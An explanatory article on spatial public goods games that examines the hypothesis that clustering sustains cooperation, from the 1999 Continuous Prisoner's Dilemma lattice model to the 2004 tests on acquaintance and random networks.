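# Does clustering sustain cooperation in spatial public goods games? The hypothesis of Killingback and Doebeli and its tests beyond lattices

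## What is a spatial public goods game, and what does clustering mean in it?

In a public goods game, a model of collective effort, each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a common pool. The pool grows by some factor, and every member receives an equal share, including those who contributed nothing. Biologists, economists and physicists use the game to study how cooperation can last when freeloaders do better than contributors. In the spatial version, players sit on a grid or some other network and play only with their neighbours, and cooperation that collapses in a freely mixing population can persist. In 1999 the evolutionary theorists Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli, with colleagues, proposed that clustering sustains this cooperation. Researchers use "clustering" to mean either a pattern of behaviour or a property of networks, and much of the dispute over the proposal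 is about which of the two sustains cooperation.

### The game and its payoffs

The players in a public goods game can be people or other organisms. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a microbial colony in which some cells release a useful chemical that spreads to every cell nearby, though only the producers use energy to make it. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries* (Hauert and Szabó, 2003) describes the laboratory version, in which an experimenter gives four players $10 each, doubles whatever they put into the pool, and splits it equally among them. If everyone invests everything, each player ends with $20, but each dollar invested returns only 50 cents to the player who put it in.

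Most models strip the choice down to two strategies. A cooperator contributes a fixed amount c, and a defector contributes nothing. In a group of G players, of whom n cooperate, the payoffs are:

- cooperator: r × n × c / G − c
- defector: r × n × c / G

The contributions are multiplied by r, the synergy factor. Setting c to 1 loses no generality, since it only fixes the unit of payoff.

Suppose that G = 5 and r = 3. A player's payoff then depends on its own choice and on how many of the other four cooperate:

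| Cooperators among the other four | Payoff if the player contributes | Payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Withholding pays 0.4 more in every row because a contribution of 1 becomes 3 in the pool, and the contributor gets back only a fifth of that, 0.6. The other 2.4 goes to the rest of the group. Each player therefore earns more by keeping its money, whatever the others do. But if all five keep it, each earns 0, whereas each would earn 2 if all contributed.

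The dilemma exists whenever r lies between 1 and G. Below 1, the pool shrinks and cooperation benefits nobody. Above G, a contributor gets back more than it puts in, although, as Hauert and Szabó point out, a defector still earns more than the cooperators in its own group. Some models, called continuous games, let players invest any non-negative amount. Killingback and Doebeli's group studied one of these, the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, which involves two players at a time.

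### Why cooperation dies out when everyone mixes

In evolutionary versions of the game, each player carries a strategy, and strategies with higher payoffs spread through reproduction or imitation, so players do not need to reason. The standard point of comparison is a well-mixed population, which *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) defines as one in which any two individuals interact with the same probability.

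Let x be the share of cooperators in a large population of this kind, and let groups form at random. A cooperator and a defector can then expect the same company: on average (G − 1)x of their co-players cooperate. The only difference between them is the cooperator's own contribution, which costs 1 and returns r/G. The cooperator's average payoff therefore differs from the defector's by r/G − 1, whatever the value of x. The usual equation for the change in x, the replicator equation, is

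dx/dt = x(1 − x)(cooperators' average payoff − defectors' average payoff).

With G = 5 and r = 3 the last bracket is always −0.4. Cooperators fall from half the population to less than 2 percent in ten units of time, and they keep declining. The sign changes only at r = G, which Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, give as the threshold for well-mixed populations. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, found the same threshold for cooperators' survival in simulations that drew each player's co-players afresh from the whole population at every step.

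In the example, a defector earns 0.4 more than a cooperator if both meet the same number of cooperators. Each additional cooperator in the group is worth 0.6 to a player, so a cooperator who meets on average two thirds of a cooperator more than a defector does earns just as much. Anything that makes cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance can therefore, in principle, help them survive. A grid does this without players choosing their partners.

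### Putting players on a lattice

In the standard set-up, each player occupies a site on a regular grid, or lattice, and has k neighbours (k is the site's degree). Each player organises a group of itself and its neighbours, and joins its neighbours' groups. On a square lattice with four neighbours per player, each group has five members, and each player belongs to five groups and adds up the payoffs from them. Simulations usually start with a random half of the players cooperating, and join opposite edges of the grid so that no site lies on a border. The 2013 review by Perc and colleagues recommends lattices of 200 to 1,600 sites a side and between 10,000 and a million rounds, because cooperators can vanish by chance in small populations.

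Some modellers simplify further by counting only the payoff a player gets from the group it organises. The two versions behave differently enough that their results are not interchangeable.

A player now copies only its neighbours, so strategies spread locally and players with the same strategy end up next to each other. How much this helps cooperators depends on the shape of the patches they form. Flores and colleagues worked out how often each nearby contribution counts towards a player's total on the four-neighbour lattice: a player's own contribution goes into five of its pools, a neighbour's into two, a diagonal site's into two, and a contribution from two steps away along a row or column into one. That makes 25 in all when everyone cooperates. Suppose that r = 3 and that cooperators fill the left half of the grid and defectors the right. A cooperator on the boundary benefits from 18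 contributions and earns 18 × 3/5 − 5 = 5.8. The defector facing it benefits from 7 and earns 4.2. The cooperator earns more, even though cooperation would die out in a mixed population at this value of r, because three of its four neighbours cooperate, compared with one of the defector's four.

Other arrangements are worse for cooperators. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −2, while each of its neighbours earns 1.2. A lone defector among cooperators earns 12 and the cooperators beside it earn 8.8, so defection spreads. Whether cooperation survives on the whole lattice depends on how often the moving patches form straight fronts and how often they leave isolated cooperators or defectors.

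### How strategies spread

Three update rules, that is, rules for replacing one strategy with another, cover most of the literature.

Under imitate-the-best, also called unconditional imitation, a player copies the neighbour with the highest payoff if that payoff is higher than its own. The rule involves no chance. Martin Nowak and Robert May used it when they introduced spatial games in 1992, according to *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011).

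Under pairwise comparison, a player picks a random neighbour and copies it with a probability that rises with the neighbour's payoff advantage. The usual formula is 1/(1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K]), where K measures noise. If the neighbour's payoff is 0.4 higher, the player copies it about 98% of the time at K = 0.1 and about 60% of the time at K = 1.

Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. The dead player's payoff plays no part. Nowak and colleagues note that the rule also describes learning, in which a player drops its strategy and copies a neighbour's, favouring successful neighbours. Mathematicians often combine this rule with weak selection, in which fitness is 1 + w × payoff and w is close to zero. With w = 0.01, payoffs of 2 and 2.4 give fitnesses of 1.02 and 1.024.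 The game then barely affects who reproduces, and mathematicians can calculate exact thresholds.

The choice of rule is not a detail. The quantity that most studies report is the critical synergy factor, r*, the value of r above which selection favours cooperation on a given network. Simulators generally take this to mean the point above which some cooperators survive, while theorists of weak selection ask whether cooperators become more abundant than defectors in the long run. Even among simulations of the same four-neighbour square lattice, with groups of five, the survival point moves a good deal:

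- Hauert and Szabó found cooperators surviving from r of about 2.4. Their players switched only to better-scoring strategies, with a probability proportional to the difference in scores.
- The 2017 review by Perc and colleagues gives 3.74 for pairwise comparison with payoffs from all five groups. Defectors disappear only above 5.49, so the lattice also shelters some defectors at values of r where mixing would eliminate them.
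- Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, found 4.526, again with pairwise comparison, but with payoffs from a single group and a small cost for changing strategy.

All three are below 5, the threshold in a mixed population, so the lattice helps cooperation in each case. But they differ so much on this one network that a fair comparison of two networks has to keep everything else in the model the same.

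### Two meanings of "clustering"

Nowak and colleagues write that cooperators prevail "by clustering in physical or other spaces". In this sense, a cluster is a group of neighbouring cooperators, or of neighbouring high investors in a continuous game. It is a pattern of strategies that forms, moves, splits and dissolves as players copy each other, while the network stays the same. According to Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and May explained their 1992 result by arguing that clusters give cooperators enough payoff to survive even with some defectors around them.

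Roca and colleagues use "clustering" for something else, the tendency of a player's neighbours to be neighbours of each other. This is a property of the network and does not depend on which players cooperate. In a social network, for example, two friends of the same person often know each other. Each such case forms a triangle of links, so a network with high clustering in this sense has many triangles.

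The clustering coefficient, C, measures clustering. A node with k neighbours has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of neighbours, and its own coefficient is the share of those pairs that are linked. C is the average of these coefficients over all nodes. On a regular lattice every node has the same coefficient, so C equals the coefficient of any one node.

On the square lattice, each site has four neighbours, to the north, east, south and west. Diagonals are not links, so none of the six pairs of neighbours is linked and C = 0. The honeycomb lattice, with three neighbours per site, also has C = 0, because its shortest loop has six links and it therefore contains no triangles. The kagome lattice is made of triangles that share corners. Each site has four neighbours, as on the square lattice, but belongs to two triangles, so two of the six pairs are linked and C = 1/3. On the triangular lattice, the six neighbours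 of a site form a ring of six links, so six of the 15 pairs are linked and C = 2/5.

On the square lattice with eight neighbours, which includes the diagonals, Flores and colleagues note that two linked players have either two or four neighbours in common, depending on the direction of the link. Players linked diagonally share two, and players linked horizontally or vertically share four. Adding these up over a player's eight neighbours gives 4 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 24. This counts each link between neighbours twice, so there are 12 links among the eight neighbours.

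| Network | Neighbours (k) | Pairs of neighbours | Pairs with a link | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Square, four neighbours | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Kagome | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Triangular | 6 | 15 | 6 | 2/5 |
| Square, eight neighbours | 8 | 28 | 12 | 3/7 |

Lattice names vary between papers, so the number of neighbours is a safer guide. Hauert and Szabó call the six-neighbour lattice a honeycomb, and Hauert's *Public goods games* (2005), a set of online simulations, uses "triangular" for the three-neighbour lattice.

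In a random network, two neighbours of a node are no more likely to be linked to each other than any other two nodes. With N nodes and an average degree of k, the probability of a link is about k/N, which is 0.0004 for 10,000 nodes with an average degree of four. Roughly the same holds for a random regular graph, in which every node has the same degree but the links are otherwise random. When such a graph is large, triangles are so rare that C is close to zero.

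### Clusters of cooperators without triangles

Cooperators can form groups on a network without triangles, as in the half-and-half example above, which uses the four-neighbour square lattice, where C is zero. In the simulations of Szabó and Hauert on the same lattice, the last cooperators near the survival threshold live in isolated colonies that move, merge and divide. Flores and colleagues placed a single patch of cooperators in a lattice of defectors, with r = 4, payoffs from all five groups and almost no noise. A cooperator with at most two cooperating neighbours always died out. Larger patches could take hold, and when they did, cooperators grew to about 54 percent of the population.

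Nor is a grid necessary. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, ran the game on a random regular graph with four links per player and a negligible C, and cooperators again survived at values of r below G. (Players who share a group without sharing a link still affect each other's payoffs, so a group game has hidden links that C does not count.)

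The difference is even larger in Hauert's simulations with groups of four, r = 3.4 and pairwise comparison. About 78 percent of players cooperate on the three-neighbour lattice, which has no triangles, and only about 28 percent on the eight-neighbour lattice, which has the highest C in the table. The eight-neighbour players met a random three of their neighbours each time, whereas the three-neighbour players always met the same three. That alone could favour cooperation on the sparser lattice, so the result doesn't show that triangles hurt cooperation.

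A high C also does not guarantee that cooperators can cluster. If everyone in a population is linked to everyone else, any two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other, so C equals 1, its maximum. But this network is a well-mixed population, where cooperators have no neighbourhood of their own to gather in.

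## What did Killingback and Doebeli claim, and on what evidence?

Killingback and Doebeli proposed the idea with the biologist Nancy Knowlton in the 1999 paper *Variable investment, the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, and the origin of cooperation*. They claimed that investment in others can grow from almost nothing when players live on a grid, because high investors benefit from being neighbours. They supported this with a simulation and a geometrical argument about how groups of investors spread.

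The 1999 model was new in starting from almost no cooperation. Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli (2004), in *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe that model in detail and rerun it. They point out that earlier lattice studies had tested whether fully developed cooperation could invade a population or persist in one. Cooperation more plausibly evolved in small steps from selfish individuals, and modelling this requires a game with more than two levels of generosity.

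### The 1999 model

In the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who invests x and meets a partner who invests y earns B(y) − C(x). The 1999 simulation used these functions:

- cost to the investor: C(I) = 0.7 × I
- benefit to the partner: B(I) = 8 × (1 − e^(−I))

An investment's cost rises in proportion to its size, while the partner's benefit levels off. An investment of 1 costs 0.7 and gives the partner 5.06. An investment of 2 costs 1.4 and gives 6.92, and no investment gives more than 8. If both players invest 1, each earns 4.36. If only one invests, that player loses 0.7 and the other earns 5.06. A player earns most by investing nothing, whatever the partner does.

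Killingback, Doebeli and Knowlton put 4,900 players on a 70 by 70 grid with opposite edges joined, so that everyone had eight neighbours. Each round went as follows:

1. Every player plays the game with all eight neighbours, making the same investment towards each, and adds up the payoffs.
2. Every player updates its investment by imitate-the-best.
3. With probability 0.01, a player's investment then mutates to a value drawn from a bell curve centred on the old one.

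At the start nobody invested more than 0.0001. The average climbed to about 1.05 and fluctuated around that level from then on.

After 2,000 to 3,000 generations, Ifti and colleagues got about the same average investment when players updated at random moments as when they updated all at once. Lowering the mutation rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent and making mutations smaller changed how fast investment rose and how much it fluctuated, but not where it settled.

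The average investment of 1.05 is well below the level that would be best for everyone. If all players invest the same amount I, each earns B(I) − C(I) per neighbour. This is highest when a little more investment adds as much benefit as cost, so 8e^(−I) = 0.7 and I = ln(8/0.7), or about 2.44. Each player would then earn 5.59 per neighbour. If everyone invested 1.05, each would earn 4.47, about 80 percent of the maximum.

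### A public good with no refund

Although the players meet in pairs, each makes a single investment that benefits its whole neighbourhood. Investing 1 lowers a player's own payoff by 5.6 in total and raises each of its eight neighbours' payoffs by 5.06, or about 40 altogether. The investment is a local public good because the investor cannot exclude any neighbour from the benefit, even one that invests nothing.

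The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma differs from the standard public goods game in that investors get no return from their own investment. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2013), in *A comment on "Towards a rigorous framework for studying 2-player continuous games"*, use this difference to classify continuous games. They call a game a Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma when a player benefits only from its partner's investment, and a Continuous Snowdrift game when the benefit depends on both investments together. In the Snowdrift game, a small investment can give the investor a net gain even without a grid.

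For the all-or-nothing public goods game, the refund can be treated as a discount. Doebeli and Hauert (2005) show in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* that a game in a group of G players is equivalent to G − 1 separate two-player games, in each of which a cooperator gives its partner r/G and bears a cost of (G − r)/(G(G − 1)). With G = 5 and r = 3, the benefit is 0.6 and the cost 0.1 per partner, and the four costs add up to 0.4, the net cost of contributing. The equivalence holds within one group. On a grid, groups also include players two steps away, whom the 1999 model leaves out.

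### Why investment falls to zero when everyone mixes

Suppose that everyone in a large well-mixed population invests 1.05, and that a mutant invests 1.15. The mutant receives the same benefit from each partner as everyone else, B(1.05), but its extra investment lowers its payoff by 0.07 per partner. Its partners gain from it, but they are a random sample of the population and no more likely than anyone else to carry the mutant's strategy. A mutant that invests 0.95 also receives B(1.05) from each partner, and its payoff is 0.07 per partner higher than everyone else's.

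As Doebeli and Hauert observe, a player's own investment changes its costs but never its benefits, so selection pushes investment down from any level to zero. Raising the benefit does not help, because a player gets no share of the benefit its own investment produces. The 1999 model therefore has no counterpart to the standard game's threshold at r = G, and any investment that lasts must be due to the grid.

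### How investors spread on the grid

The mechanism is easiest to see if players invest either a fixed amount or nothing. Let B and C now be the benefit and cost of that investment per neighbour. An investor always pays 8C, and every player earns B for each neighbour who invests.

A lone investor earns −8C while each of its neighbours earns B. It copies one of them and stops investing.

In a 2 by 2 block, each investor has the other three as neighbours and earns 3B − 8C. A non-investor beside the block touches two investors and earns 2B, and one that touches only a corner earns B. If B is greater than 8C, the investors earn more than all 12 players around them, those players copy them, and the block becomes 4 by 4. If B is less than 8C, each investor has a non-investing neighbour who earns more, and the block disappears in one step.

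A 3 by 3 block does better because the investor in the middle of each side has five investing neighbours, while the non-investor opposite has three. The same counts apply along any long straight boundary between investors and non-investors.

| Investors | Best-paid investor on the edge | Best-paid non-investor | Spreads if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | −8C | B | never |
| 2 by 2 block | 3B − 8C | 2B | B > 8C |
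| 3 by 3 block | 5B − 8C | 3B | B > 4C |

With B = 6 and C = 1, the investors in a 2 by 2 block earn 10 and the non-investors beside them earn 12, so the block disappears. In a 3 by 3 block, the investors on the sides earn 22 and the highest-earning non-investors earn 18. Twelve of the 16 surrounding players start to invest, and the block keeps growing. The corner investors earn 10, less than some of the non-investors next to them. They keep investing because, under imitate-the-best, they copy their highest-earning neighbour, the centre, which earns 40. If players copied a random neighbour instead, the corner investors would be much more likely to stop investing.

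But investors do not take over completely. With the same values, a lone non-investor in a field of investors earns 48, and its eight neighbours copy it. The patch of non-investors then shrinks from nine sites to five, then to one, and the cycle repeats. If B is 3, a 3 by 3 block neither grows nor shrinks.

EvoLudo, Hauert's online collection of simulations, gives an equivalent condition for cooperator clusters to survive in the two-strategy Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, clusters survive under a deterministic update rule roughly when T < S + 5/3, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and S the payoff for cooperating against a defector. In terms of B and C, this is B > 4C. Noise tends to narrow the range of payoffs in which clusters survive. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, reports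 that cooperation drops abruptly near T = 5/3 in Nowak and May's version of the game, in which S is 0, with eight neighbours and imitate-the-best.

### Why the average settles near 1.05

The block counts also explain why investment rises gradually and why it stops where it does. Suppose a block of players invests slightly more than everyone around it. The table still applies if B is the extra benefit to each neighbour and C the extra cost. For small differences, the ratio of extra benefit to extra cost is 8e^(−I)/0.7, which falls as investment I rises.

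- Near zero the ratio is 11.4, so even a 2 by 2 block of slightly higher investors spreads.
- At an investment of 0.36 it has fallen to 8, and only larger blocks spread from then on.
- At ln(8/2.8), or 1.05, it reaches 4, and blocks of higher investors stop growing altogether.

The simulated average settled at this level. The jointly best investment is 2.44, where the ratio falls to 1, but players at the edge of a block need a ratio of 4 to expand it. The simulated population is a shifting patchwork rather than two uniform groups with a front between them, so the match calls for some caution, but it is good evidence that investment rises because blocks spread.

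A block can start from a single mutation. A mutant with a higher investment does not spread in uniform surroundings, because its neighbours earn more than it does. But if the mutation occurs at the centre of an existing 3 by 3 block, the mutant still earns far more than the eight players around it, so they all copy it and the new investment fills the block. Lower investments can form blocks in the same way, but below 1.05 only the higher ones then expand.

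### Who proposed the hypothesis

Ifti and colleagues attribute the conjecture that clustering sustains cooperation to the 1999 paper, so the credit belongs to Killingback, Doebeli and Knowlton. Killingback and Doebeli's 2002 paper, *The continuous prisoner's dilemma and the evolution of cooperation through reciprocal altruism*, is about repeated encounters in which players can adjust their investments from round to round.

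It is easy to add Christoph Hauert to the list by mistake, because he has written about public goods games on lattices and has also worked with Killingback and Doebeli. His own list of *Publications* shows that these were separate projects. He wrote the lattice papers with Szabó. His papers with Killingback and Doebeli begin in 2004, and the one from 2010, *Diversity of Cooperation in the Tragedy of the Commons*, deals with the overuse of shared resources. (Hauert's list gives its title as "Cooperation and Defection in the Tragedy of the Commons".)

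In their 2005 review, Doebeli and Hauert write that cooperators survive by forming clusters, but they present this as the common finding of many studies, including the 1999 paper. They also report that cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma persist over a wider range of payoffs on random regular graphs than on lattices, which they find surprising because compact clusters form less easily on random graphs. Neither statement makes Hauert an author of the conjecture, and the finding about random graphs counts against one reading of it.

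### Which kind of clustering?

Ifti and colleagues word the hypothesis in two ways and cite the 1999 paper for both. When they discuss the grid, they write that "higher investing individuals benefit from clustering together". When they discuss other networks, they write that the mechanism behind cooperation on lattices is "their clustering properties", where "clustering" refers to the network.

One claim is that investment persists because high investors are neighbours of each other and so receive more than the low investors beside them. A different claim is that the grid sustains investment because it has many triangles, so a network with a higher clustering coefficient should, other things being equal, sustain investment more easily.

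The block argument supports the claim about investors, but triangles play no obvious part in it. In a 2 by 2 block on the four-neighbour grid, which has a clustering coefficient of 0, each investor has two investing neighbours and each non-investor beside the block has one. On the eight-neighbour grid, with a clustering coefficient of 3/7, the numbers are three and two. Along a straight front, they are three and one on the four-neighbour grid, and five and three on the eight-neighbour grid. The investor's lead is one neighbour in the block and two along the front on both grids, because the diagonal links add as many investing neighbours for the non-investors as for the investors.

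On the four-neighbour grid, a 2 by 2 block spreads if the benefit is more than four times the cost, and a straight front advances if the benefit is more than twice the cost. These thresholds are half those for eight neighbours only because an investor with four neighbours pays the cost four times instead of eight.

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a 3 by 3 block of investors on the four-neighbour grid grows to 13 and then stops, because the non-investors in its notches earn too much to switch. At the corresponding values on the eight-neighbour grid, 6 and 1, the block keeps growing. This may be because of the triangles, or only because each player has more neighbours in the block. Comparing the two grids cannot separate these explanations, because adding the diagonals both creates triangles and doubles the number of neighbours.

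## Why did a test need other networks, and what did the first one find?

Investment persists on the grid in the 1999 model, which has many triangles, but the triangles may not be the reason. Testing this requires changing the clustering coefficient and measuring investment. Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli first tried this in 2004. They enlarged the neighbourhoods on the grid, then moved the game to two other kinds of network, one with many triangles and one with almost none. Investment survived with up to about 150 links per player on the clustered networks, but only up to about 20 on the others. The researchers saw this as strong support for the hypothesis, but the two kinds of network also differ in other ways.

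### Larger neighbourhoods on the grid

In the 1999 model each player plays with the eight players around it, which is everyone within a radius of 1. A radius of 2 gives each player 24 neighbours in a 5 by 5 square, and a radius of 3 gives it 48. Ifti and colleagues wanted to know how large the neighbourhoods could become before the grid stopped protecting investment. They kept the game, the cost and benefit functions and the mutation rate of the 1999 model, used a 70 by 70 grid, and averaged 500 runs for each radius.

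The last column of the table gives their results. The other columns follow from the geometry of the grid.

| Radius | Neighbours (k) | C | Steps to the farthest player | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.43 | 35 | about 1.05 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.52 | 18 | nearly the same |
| 3 | 48 | 0.54 | 12 | about 0.85 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.55 | 9 | about 0.6 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.55 | 7 | about 0.04 |

To calculate C for a radius R, count the ordered pairs of players in the square around a player who are within R of each other. Along one dimension there are S = 3R² + 3R + 1 such pairs of positions, so in two dimensions there are S². This includes the pairs in which a player is matched with itself, (2R + 1)² of them, and those that involve the central player, 2k of them. Removing both and dividing by the number of ordered pairs of neighbours gives

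C = [S² − (2R + 1)² − 2k] / [k(k − 1)].

For R = 1 this is (49 − 9 − 16)/56, or 3/7. As the radius grows, C approaches 9/16, about 0.56, and most of the increase comes between radius 1 and radius 2.

At radius 5, investment started fairly high, then fell almost to zero and sometimes reached it. The same happens in a well-mixed population, although here each player had only 120 of 4,899 possible neighbours (2.4 percent). Joining opposite edges of the grid did not change the result. Larger grids gave similar averages with smaller fluctuations, contrary to the 1999 paper's expectation that the limit would depend on grid size. Small grids can mislead, because on a 30 by 30 grid with a radius of 4 the fluctuations were so large that investment dropped to zero in many runs.

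Ifti and colleagues suggest that in larger neighbourhoods the players near the edge of a group of investors are exposed to more outsiders, whose easy earnings tempt them to invest less. The block counts from the 1999 game partly support this. A square block of investors no wider than the radius can never grow, because a player beside it has every member as a neighbour. That player benefits from one more investor than any member does and invests nothing. In the 1999 game the extra benefit of a slightly higher investment is at most 11.4 times the extra cost. At that ratio, the smallest square block that can expand has 4 players at radius 1, 16 at radius 2 and 49 at radius 5.

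But the counts do not explain the whole decline. A large radius helps a wide block, because players outside can see and copy the investors with high payoffs deeper inside. Along a straight front, the benefit has to be more than 4 times the cost at radius 1, but only 2.67 times at radius 2. Investment in the simulations was not higher at radius 2 than at radius 1, as it would have been if it depended only on straight fronts.

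The table is a poor test of whether triangles sustain investment, because enlarging the neighbourhood always changes degree, distance and clustering together. Between the first row and the last, C rises by more than a quarter and investment almost disappears. The hypothesis predicts the opposite if nothing else changes, but the number of neighbours also grows fifteenfold and the distance to the farthest player falls from 35 steps to 7. Either change could hide a benefit from triangles.

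### Playing with some neighbours and copying others

In the 1999 model, players copy the investments of the same neighbours they play with. Ifti and colleagues also ran the game with two separate radii, an interaction radius for playing and a learning radius for copying. When the two differed by 1 or more, investment fell to zero, whichever was larger.

They then tried fractional radii to see how small a difference mattered. A player with a radius of 2.2, for example, includes everyone within radius 2, and each player in the next ring with a probability of 0.2 (0.04 at the corners). With an interaction radius of 2, average investment was the same at learning radii of 1.8 and 2.2. It was very small at 1.5 and zero at 1.4. Cooperation therefore fails once the radii differ by about 0.5.

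In all these runs, players earned their payoffs on the same network, which had a clustering coefficient of 0.52, so the triangles among a player's partners were not enough to sustain investment. Ifti and colleagues think that players with a large learning radius see successful low investors whom their own partners do not have to face, and are tempted to copy them. With a large interaction radius, too many low investors take advantage of each high investor.

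They also let the radii evolve. Each player started with two random radii between 1 and 4, and a player who copied a neighbour's investment also copied its radii, with occasional mutations. The two radii moved towards each other, and investment then stayed almost as high as in the 1999 model, although it fluctuated more.

This model's sensitivity to a mismatch is not a feature of spatial games in general. Wu and Wang (2007), in *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods*, studied players who either cooperate or defect on a 200 by 200 square lattice and update by pairwise comparison. Each player played with its four nearest neighbours. When players could also copy their next-nearest neighbours, cooperation increased, and cooperators eliminated defectors if the cost of cooperating was low enough. But when players could copy anyone in the population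 and updated one at a time, cooperators died out whatever the cost of cooperating.

Wu and Wang contrast this with work by Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues, who found that under weak selection, with death-birth or imitation updating, cooperators do best when the two networks are identical. Wu and Wang suspect that the update rule explains the difference. A later set of simulations, *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement*, includes the public goods game. Under two of its three update rules, cooperation first decreased as players copied from farther away, then recovered or stopped decreasing.

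The safest way to test clustering is to use the same network for interaction and learning, as Ifti and colleagues did when they moved from lattices to other networks.

### Building an acquaintance network

Ifti and colleagues needed networks with many triangles and networks with few. For the first kind they used an algorithm from Davidsen, Ebel and Bornholdt, in *Emergence of a small world from local interactions*, which imitates the way people get to know each other. The population has a fixed size, and a link means that two people are acquainted. The algorithm repeats two steps:

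1. Pick a person at random. This person picks two of their acquaintances at random and introduces them to each other, and a link forms if they had not met. A person with fewer than two acquaintances links to a random member of the population instead.
2. With a small probability p, remove a random person together with all their links. A newcomer with one randomly chosen acquaintance takes their place.

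Every successful introduction creates a triangle, because the two people already share the acquaintance who introduced them. Removals keep the network from filling up with links. After enough repetitions, the network reaches a steady state in which individual links change but the overall statistics stay the same.

The only adjustable quantity is p. If p is small, people stay in the network longer and collect more acquaintances. The table shows this effect in networks of 7,000 people. Davidsen and colleagues report the averages and clustering coefficients, and the standard deviations follow from their figures.

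| p | Average degree | Standard deviation of degree | C | C of a random network with the same average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 14.9 | 26 | 0.45 | 0.0021 |
| 0.01 | 49.1 | 106 | 0.52 | 0.0070 |
| 0.0025 | 149.2 | 278 | 0.63 | 0.021 |

A second paper by Ebel, Davidsen and Bornholdt, *Dynamics of social networks*, gives the relation between these quantities as 1 − C = p × (average degree − 1). With p = 0.0025 and an average degree of 149.2, the right-hand side is 0.37, so C is 0.63. Since p also fixes the average degree, a researcher who uses this algorithm cannot raise C without changing the degree.

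For comparison, Ifti and colleagues used the simplest random network, in which every pair of players is equally likely to be linked and triangles are rare.

### What the network test found

The game was again the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma with the 1999 cost and benefit functions, and players again used imitate-the-best. Each player played with everyone it was linked to, and players updated one at a time, at random moments. For each network size, the authors averaged the results over 100 different networks.

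They varied the connectivity, the share of possible links that exist. At a connectivity of 1 the population is well mixed and investment falls to zero. Below a threshold connectivity, a small average investment persists, and it increases steadily as links become sparser.

With 6,000 players, the threshold was a connectivity of about 0.025 on the acquaintance networks and 0.003 on the random networks. Multiplying these by the 5,999 other players gives an average of about 150 and 18 links per player. (The authors round the second number to 20.) When they changed the population size, the average number of links per player at the threshold stayed about the same on both kinds of network.

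Ifti and colleagues reason that clustering is the fundamental difference between the two kinds of network, so it must be what lets cooperation survive with so many more neighbours. They call the result "a very strong argument" for the hypothesis, and in their conclusions they say they have verified it. In their abstract they put the critical degree on clustered networks at about ten times that on random ones, although their values of 150 for clustered networks and 20 for random ones differ by a factor of 7.5. They also suggest that globalisation may make cooperation less likely to last, because it adds links to social and economic networks.

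The grid results give the argument some extra support. Investment on the grid almost disappeared at 120 neighbours, far above the limit for random networks. The three cases compare as follows, with the figures for the acquaintance network taken from the 7,000-person example whose average degree is 149:

| Network | Degree at which investment disappears | C at that point | Do players have equal degrees? | Average number of steps between two players |
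|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | about 120 | 0.55 | yes | 5.1 |
| Acquaintance | about 150 | 0.63 | no, very unequal | 2.4 |
| Random | about 20 | 0.003 | roughly | about 2.9 |

Cooperation survives with many more neighbours on both clustered networks than on the random one. The acquaintance network also has very unequal degrees, and the grid has longer distances, but neither of these differences is common to both networks, so only clustering could explain both results. That is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but two flawed comparisons are still weaker evidence than one clean one, because each result may have a different cause.

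Comparisons within each kind of clustered network also count against the hypothesis. On the acquaintance networks, as on the grid, investment falls as links are added, even though C rises, from 0.45 at an average degree of 15 to 0.63 at 149. So the effect of clustering doesn't outweigh that of degree, and the evidence for the hypothesis comes entirely from comparing one kind of network with another.

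### Some players have far more links than others

In the acquaintance network with an average degree of 149, the standard deviation of degree is 278. A few players, usually called hubs, have many hundreds of links, while most have fewer than the average. The critical average of 150 therefore does not describe a typical player, who may well have a much smaller neighbourhood. In a random network with an average degree of 20, by contrast, the standard deviation is between 4 and 5, so almost everyone has between 10 and 30 links.

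Hubs could sustain investment without any triangles, because each player's payoff is the sum of what it earns from all its neighbours. Suppose a hub and its 500 neighbours all invest 1. The hub earns 4.36 from each neighbour, or 2,180 in total. A neighbour with 20 links can earn at most 160, since no investment gives a partner more than 8. The hub's neighbours with 20 links therefore copy it, unless they are also linked to a bigger hub. If the hub raises its investment to 1.2 and its neighbours follow, it earns about 2,375. If it stops investing and they follow, it earns nothing from them and loses its influence. Over time, this favours hubs that invest.

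Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, describe the same feedback for players who either cooperate or defect, and show that it depends on how the model counts payoffs. Unequal degrees favour cooperation if players add up their payoffs, as in the 2004 model, but the advantage can disappear if they average them over the number of games. On networks where everyone has the same degree, choosing between adding and averaging only changes the strength of selection.

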